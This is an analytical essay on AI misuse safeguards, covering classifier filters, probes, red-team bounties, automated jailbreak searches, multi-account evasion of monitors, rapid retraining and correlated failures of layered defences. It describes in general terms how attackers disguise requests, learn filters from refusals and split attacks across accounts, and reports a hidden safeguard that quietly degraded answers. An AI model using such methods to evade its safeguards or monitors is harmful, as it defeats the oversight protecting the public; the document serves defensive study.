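Anthropic tested the idea in two ways. It first invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and the central estimate is 4,720. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unrestricted model's, or all ten with even half that detail.

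The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a milder version and ran automated tests on it using jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

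The two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the version with modest drawbacks faced automated tests. The fall from 86% to 4.4% is for the same model with and without filters, so it is direct evidence that filters stop attacks people have already written, but weaker evidence that they stop people who adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for finding flaws) found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

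### Checking the question and answer together

Anthropic's researchers then looked for more weaknesses in that design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the question, which the output classifier hasn't. Both attacks work because each classifier checks only half of the conversation.

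The first change was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the old design by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

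The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run because it used a larger model to check answers. The next version reduced the compute with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can produce many false positives, since they only trigger a second check. It uses about a third as much compute as the larger classifier, and about a tenth of traffic reaches the second stage, so the cascade uses roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

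The last change replaced the small classifier with a probe. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers from every layer of the model's network by learned weights and adds them up:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

The list ψ_t contains the model's internal activations at token t, W contains the weights, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a medium-sized open model, a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

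Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent sentences. If the training data applies a single label to each whole conversation, a simple method teaches the probe to score the shared opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

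In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores, which at this stage can be positive or negative:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a mildly suspicious score of 2 and the classifier a reassuring −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would go through. In tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges, a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well.

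Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing required.

| System | Cost relative to first row | Vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused |
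|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result in the table. The gain in security is probably real, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally secure, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as 13 vulnerabilities against 2 about one time in four. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large between them and the first system less than one time in twenty. This calculation treats all the queries as alike, but the bounties and some of the questions changed between tests.

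The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate it published for the first generation. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design for these tests, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third.

A bounty can miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Bounty participants also found none for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

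### Results from outside the companies

The best-known independent result is the rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours that UK AISI measured between two systems. In data from a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the obvious rival explanation, that the later model was more capable and so better at detecting attacks. A more capable model may even be easier to attack, if it can process a language or code that the weaker filter around it can't.

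Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at UK AISI, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about 5 hours to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. General capability can't explain this gap, because the model was the same. Davies attributes it to the developer's targeted investment in a narrow set of biology requests. That investment could include refusal training as well as filters, so the comparison is stronger evidence for layered safeguards as a package than for filters alone.

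OpenAI has published a test that does isolate the effect of its filters. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off and 10.0% with it on. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, the rate fell to zero.

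The drop from 83% to 10% is strong evidence that filters add substantial protection, since the model and the attack stayed the same. The drop to zero is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew which attack it had to stop, and an adaptive attacker would have changed the attack.

UK AISI's specialists did adapt their attacks. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The institute later tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks as testing continued. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar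 ones.

These hours probably understate the difficulty for an outsider. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the written reasoning of the model that made the blocking decisions, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this. The times are also for cyber requests, so six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean protection had weakened from the seven hours UK AISI recorded for biology.

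Cyber is harder to protect, and OpenAI's own tests suggest this is because high-risk cyber cases are harder to detect. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The design is close to Anthropic's cascade, with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a slower model that reasons about whether to block them.

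### What a price can and can't show

On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for Grok 4.5 to a lower bound of about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks found for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18 to 231, but produced none for Fable 5 or Sol. FAR.AI also found none for the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

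Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. This is a reasonable reading, but the leaderboard can't confirm it because nobody tested the same models with their filters off, and the companies may also differ in how well they train their models to refuse.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. A thousand failures in a row make it unlikely that more than about 3 in 1,000 random combinations work, but they don't rule out a rate of one in 10,000. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate over 10,000 of them would be working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about nine times out of ten.

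The results for the two OpenAI models depend heavily on the testing method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI broke versions of both within hours. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably due to the attackers, since UK AISI's specialists adapted their attacks and FAR.AI's toolkit didn't. If a specialist charged $200 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost $1,600, far less than $14,000. But the leaderboard represents unskilled attackers, who may matter most for weapons because they have the most to gain from a model's help.

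FAR.AI's counts may also be too low. People who checked 600 of the responses by hand found that the automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. Similar errors across the models don't change the ranking, but even a count of zero may have missed some jailbreaks.

Results for newer models point to continued progress, though they measure single breaks rather than universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan held a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates reflect the combined effects of training and filters.

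OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol partly because of new safety training techniques. This also makes it harder to credit filters alone. Better training is a layer too, so the improvement supports defence in depth, but it doesn't show how much the filters added.

### Protection in chosen places

The strongest results all come from subjects that companies chose to protect. A classifier for biological weapons doesn't block fraud, and broad filters produce more false positives. UK AISI notes that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to protect, because the filter can block more of it without disrupting ordinary work. Cybersecurity is harder to protect because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

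Progress in one subject may not carry over to others. FAR.AI's expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, it found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cheapest cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24.

Attackers can also go to another company. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to break some recent models and about 5 hours to break others. A person who wants weapons advice can try several services and use the least protected one. One company's filters therefore protect the public only to the extent that its model can do things that less protected models can't.

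The problem is worse with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A user can leave out the filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Even the hosted version of such a model may have little protection. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

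UK AISI argues that filters on the leading models are still valuable because they give governments and companies time to prepare. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and later in cheaper ones. If the first systems are well defended, preparations such as fixing software flaws can begin before anyone can use the ability freely. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In December 2025 it estimated that closed models led open ones by four to eight months, which would make the buffer short.

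### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

Filters might still protect the public when an attacker gets past them, if the bypass makes the model's answer worse. Researchers call this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". Filters should increase it because the attacker has to disguise the request, and often the answer too, so the model has to handle the disguise as well as the task.

Anthropic measured the tax for two attacks that had got past its first classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the second attack left the model about 15% of its advantage over guessing. A novice who relied on such answers for a long laboratory procedure would probably fail.

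However, the milder of the two attacks preserved about half of the model's advantage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve more. Timm and colleagues cite more recent research indicating that the tax disappears as models become more capable.

OpenAI's results are consistent with this. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 scored 83.0% with the jailbreak OpenAI tested and 83.6% without it. That jailbreak mostly failed once the filters were on, so the test can't show how much a successful bypass reduces performance. UK AISI's jailbreaks did get past the filters, and they appeared to preserve the model's ability on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. Companies therefore can't count on a successful jailbreak of a current model to produce a poor answer.

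## Can attackers learn a filter from its refusals?

Anyone who sends a request to a filtered model finds out whether it got through. The main argument behind the filter paradox is that an attacker who collects enough of these results can work out what the filter blocks and get around it. Researchers have shown that this can work against commercial filters, but it takes a great many requests, and much of the defense depends on noticing them.

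### What a yes or no reveals

Suppose a crude filter blocks any message with more than a certain number of suspicious words, and that limit is somewhere from 0 to 1,023. An attacker could send a message with 512 suspicious words, see whether it passes, and rule out half the possible limits. Ten tests that each halve the remaining possibilities would find the exact limit, because 2^10 = 1,024.

A safety classifier has no single limit of this kind, and people can word a request in countless ways, so an attacker needs far more tests. In Lowd and Meek's study, spammers needed thousands of test messages even against simple word-counting filters.

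Some tests also reveal more than others. If p is the chance that a request passes, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When half of all requests pass the filter, an attacker learns one bit from each test. When only one request in 1,000 passes, the attacker learns about 0.011 bits per test on average, and so needs nearly 90 tests to learn as much. A strict filter therefore reveals little at first, because the attacker already expects a block.

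Getting past a filter doesn't show that the answer is correct, either. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons and received feedback on how good each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight, after an average of 50 hours. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question. A novice who wants a weapon has nobody to grade the answers, so can't easily tell which ones are useful.

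Two results show how much attackers can learn about a filter by trial and error. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the filtering behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85. That rate measures how well they imitated the filters, and imitating a filter does not by itself bypass it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using only the record of which requests passed.

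The search took about 660,000 queries (roughly $330) against Anthropic's system and 800,000 (roughly $210) against OpenAI's. The attack was cheap, but it still required skill. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

### Noticing the search

UK AISI ran its search on accounts exempt from bans. It notes that repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably lead to a ban.

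How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how many accounts the attacker can get. Suppose a filter blocks half of an attacker's 660,000 requests. If the company bans an account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts to send them all. If it bans after 10, the attacker would need 33,000. But a strict limit also catches honest customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 20,000 of them would reach the ten-block limit.

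How much a rate limit slows an attacker also depends on how many accounts the attacker has. At 1,000 requests a day per account, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000 requests, while 1,000 accounts would finish within a day.

Some organisations can get that many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. An attacker with that reseller's resources could easily continue after losing 3,300 accounts, but losing 33,000 would be harder, since that is more than all three campaigns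 used together.

Using large numbers of accounts also leaves traces. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, although that campaign alone accounted for more than 13 million exchanges. Most of the companies' prompts looked harmless individually. A search for a jailbreak should be easier to notice, because it produces a long series of blocked requests about dangerous subjects.

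A company has to look beyond single requests to notice such a series. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes classifiers that review conversations after the model has answered. These can be more powerful than the live filters because no user is waiting for them. The company also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looked for groups of harmful requests across a user's separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but people could still often get past it by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts.

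Some of the same researchers then built a monitor to catch cyberattacks that are split across many user accounts (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning and groups it with similar earlier requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

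Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared the new monitor with one that read a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
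| 100 | Groups across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and the error rates are too high for a large service to block conversations on this evidence alone. With a false positive rate of 1.47%, a company that handles a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. Harmful conversations are also likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A company might do better to use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review.

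For two months, six red-teamers who could see all of the monitor's scores and groupings attacked successive versions of it, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to scatter an attack across several groups, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. It did so because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same prompt after switching IDs. Anyone who learns a filter by trial and error has to do something similar, since each test is a small change to the last. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise an attack can still evade the monitor.

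*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) later tested a similar design, which judges requests in groups, against automated searches. The defence cut the success rates of two existing attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time. Grouping requests is thus a good defence against searches built for filters with no memory, but a company can't count on it against an attacker who has planned for it.

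### Retraining after a bypass

If a company can't stop every attacker from finding a jailbreak, it can try to make the jailbreaks stop working soon afterward. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers put less effort into building a filter nobody can get past and more into repairing it quickly. When the company finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes many imitations of it for other harmful requests. The company then retrains the filter on these imitations, mixed with harmless prompts.

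Peng and colleagues tried this on six types of attack, giving the filter one example of each. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for variants of them. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12% when the filter trained on the original examples alone and 1.3% when it also trained on the largest set of imitations. The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than the old one.

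Like Lowd and Meek's work on spam, the experiment did not let attackers study the retrained filter and attack again. Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance. They assumed that the company would detect successful jailbreaks afterwards, and warned that fast repair may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm.

Anthropic has argued that weapons are often different. In its 2025 report, it assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. On those figures, a jailbreak that Anthropic discovers promptly would stop working long before the novice finished. But a jailbreak that nobody reports could keep working indefinitely, and Anthropic allows weeks to months to fix more fundamental weaknesses.

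Repairs have since become faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used in a live product since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting examples. Software then writes about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, checks them, keeps those the current filter handles badly and some easy ones, and retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The software failed twice to fix the other, an attack in a language with little training data, before people took over.

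Ming and colleagues measured how retraining changed the filter's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false positives. On the last of six threats they followed closely, a new way of disguising requests, the filter scored 58 at the start, 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats, and 97 after a round on this one. That last round also raised its score from 77 to 92 on a published attack of the same kind that it hadn't trained on. The filter learned the whole type from a few examples, but somebody had to find those examples first, which was Ranum's complaint about lists of known threats.

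The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat. The company retrains on material that attackers wrote, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that doctored jailbreaks could corrupt the retrained filter. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each round partly to prevent this.

Retraining may do less against an automated search than against a single clever prompt, because the attacker can run the search again after a repair. UK AISI warns that its method is a general algorithm and that improving the classifiers may not be enough to stop it. To finish 660,000 queries within ten days, the software would have to send 66,000 a day, which is easy for a computer but a lot of traffic to hide. Fast retraining and monitoring therefore support each other, since retraining forces the attacker to repeat the search and each search risks detection.

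### Hidden and visible filters

A company can also give attackers less to learn from by sending the same refusal whatever caused it, so that they can't tell which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues' work suggests that knowing the layer helps attackers. Identical refusals still reveal that a request was blocked. To hide that, the system has to return something that looks like a normal answer.

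Anthropic hid some of its safeguards from users when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If the model's biology or cyber classifiers flagged a request, the user saw a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. But the safeguards for requests to help develop rival frontier models "will not be visible to the user", according to Anthropic's safety documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. According to Fortune (2026), the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

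Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports a practical worry that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June and began sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

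"Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, wrote in a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The company said hidden safeguards could be narrower, and so could ship sooner with very few false positives. It said visible ones would be easier to work around, and keeping them robust would mean more false positives for honest users until the classifiers improved. This prediction is plausible, but Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures to test it.

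In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key needs to be secret, and users can change it whenever they like. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general, and it is a good reason to test a filter against people who know how it works.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits a filter imperfectly, because a filter has no key. Someone who guesses 127 of a key's 128 bits correctly learns nothing from coming so close, whereas a prompt that almost passes a filter can be a useful starting point for the next attempt. The nearest thing to changing the key is retraining the filter, which takes hours or days. Kerckhoffs was also writing about an enemy who knows the design, and a company can publish its filter's design without explaining every block.

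Hiding the blocks also has weaknesses. A developer who asks for help with training a model can run the code, measure the result and compare it with another model's advice, so they may soon notice a poor answer. Advice about laboratory work is harder to check, but an honest scientist blocked by mistake would get bad advice without warning. Users also can't report errors they don't know about. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it asked people to report mistaken flags so it could correct the classifiers.

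Anthropic's current refusals are a compromise. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, gives an example in which the system returns the category "cyber" and one sentence explaining that the request could enable cyber harm. spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a third-party summary, lists four categories: cyber, biology, the development of competing models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the category also shows which classifier blocked the request, which distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model. In Anthropic's own apps, people who use Fable 5 or its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, see when they are switched to another model.

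An attacker therefore learns which layer responded, which a uniform refusal would not reveal. But the documented example contains no score and doesn't identify the words that triggered the block. Naming one of four categories gives the attacker at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per block, and usually much less, since someone who asks about malware can already guess that the category will be "cyber". An honest user learns enough to know what happened and to appeal.

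### What the attacker gains

UK AISI's attack allows a rough comparison between a model with and without a filter. The institute got past the model's own refusals with a basic jailbreak found by a person, a kind it describes as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Getting past the classifiers took hundreds of thousands more queries and months more research, even though the attacker was highly skilled, adapted to the defence and faced no bans. This is evidence against the middle claim, that a further filter adds little against an attacker who adapts.

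The middle claim is stronger once the software exists. The classifier could then add only a few hundred dollars in queries and the risk of detection for an attacker who has a working copy and a supply of accounts. How much a filter helps against such people depends largely on how well the company watches its traffic, and the published tests leave that uncertain. The filter keeps most of its value against people who can't build or obtain the software.

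This evidence gives little support to the strong claim. Yao and colleagues and UK AISI used the blocks to learn how to get past the filter, which an attacker wouldn't need to know if there were no filter. The leak would make a system less secure only if the refusals also helped an attacker with something else, and helped more than the blocks hindered. If the developer trained the filter and the model on the same rules, a detailed refusal from the filter might suggest how to word a request so that the model will accept it. But the model's own refusals already offer such clues, often in full sentences. A more serious possibility is a refusal that reveals a fact about the outside world, such as whether a piece of software has a flaw, because the attacker could use that fact without getting past the filter.

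## Do the layers fail together?

Layering filters multiplies their protection only if they miss different attacks. If they share a weakness, an attack that gets past one will usually get past the rest. Few people who recommend layers measure whether the layers miss the same attacks. "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

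### The arithmetic of shared misses

In the earlier example, three layers each missed one attack in ten, and because their misses were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 got through all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same calculation to ten safeguards, which gives one failure in ten billion.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers through a shared weakness, such as a language that none of them handles well. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss some fraction m of the other 95%:

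0.05 + 0.95 × m = 0.10

This gives m = 0.053. The share of attacks that get past all three layers is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501

or about one in 20, which is 50 times worse than one in 1,000. Someone who tested each layer separately would see no difference between the two systems, because every layer misses 10% in both.

The attacker's effort also depends on whether they can tell which layer blocked a request. If three unrelated layers each let through one attempt in ten, getting past all three in a single attempt takes about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can find something that passes the first layer, keep it, and move on to the second, which takes about 30 tries in total.

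| Layers | Attacks missed, unrelated misses | Attacks missed, 5% shared weakness | Average tries, all layers at once | Average tries, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% | 10 billion | 100 |

The figures for the number of tries hold only if the layers' misses are unrelated. The figures for beating one layer at a time also require the separate solutions to work together, but a disguise that gets past one filter may trigger another or confuse the model. Beating the layers one at a time is also harder if every refusal looks the same, because the attacker can't tell which layer blocked the attempt.

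For any two layers that check the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When both layers miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint misses, from 1% to 1.9%. The shared weakness in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, but the second layer still cuts the misses almost in half. Correlation makes an extra layer less valuable, but the layer is worthless only if it misses everything the first one misses.

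### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases.

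The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 126 inputs, about a tenth of the actual number.

Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and the shared faults they examined appeared at both universities. In one, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot one of the possible arrangements. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

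Differences in difficulty are enough to cause joint failures, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in work that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites. Suppose that half of all attacks are easy to spot and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each filter misses 18%. Every filter still misses 10% overall. Even if the filters have nothing else in common, three of them together miss

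(0.02³ + 0.18³) / 2 = 0.0029

or about three attacks in 1,000 instead of one.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. More recent results with AI-written programs are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one study in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models helped less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

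The radar inputs were also random, while an attacker deliberately looks for the hard cases. A company therefore has even less reason than a software engineer to assume independence. It can't easily confirm independence by testing, either. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs with extremely low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To check a claim of one failure in ten billion attacks, a company would need to run tens of billions of them.

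### Weak defences in combination

Image recognition researchers asked early on whether several weak AI defences add up to a strong one. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by slightly changing the pixels, and researchers had proposed many detectors to catch such images. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors from separate teams and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

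He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter a picture, using the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Fooling the undefended classifier took a distortion of 0.11, and fooling it along with all three detectors took 0.18, which is 60% more but still too little for a person to notice. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

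The three detectors worked in different ways, so the result is evidence against the idea that variety alone gives security. But the attacker in these experiments could calculate which pixels to change because they had complete access to the classifier and the detectors, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Distortion is also a measure of how visible an attack is, and a poor measure of how long the attack takes to develop.

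Eight years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the defences were filters, and the attack success rate was above 90% for three of them and 71% for the fourth, PIGuard. A red-teaming competition also drew more than 500 people, who together beat every defence they faced.

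The filters shared a weakness. Three of the four were small classifiers that their developers had trained in much the same way, on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary messages when read out of context, so a filter could have caught them only by blocking many genuine messages too. Nasr and colleagues reported that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and concluded that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. But they called filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

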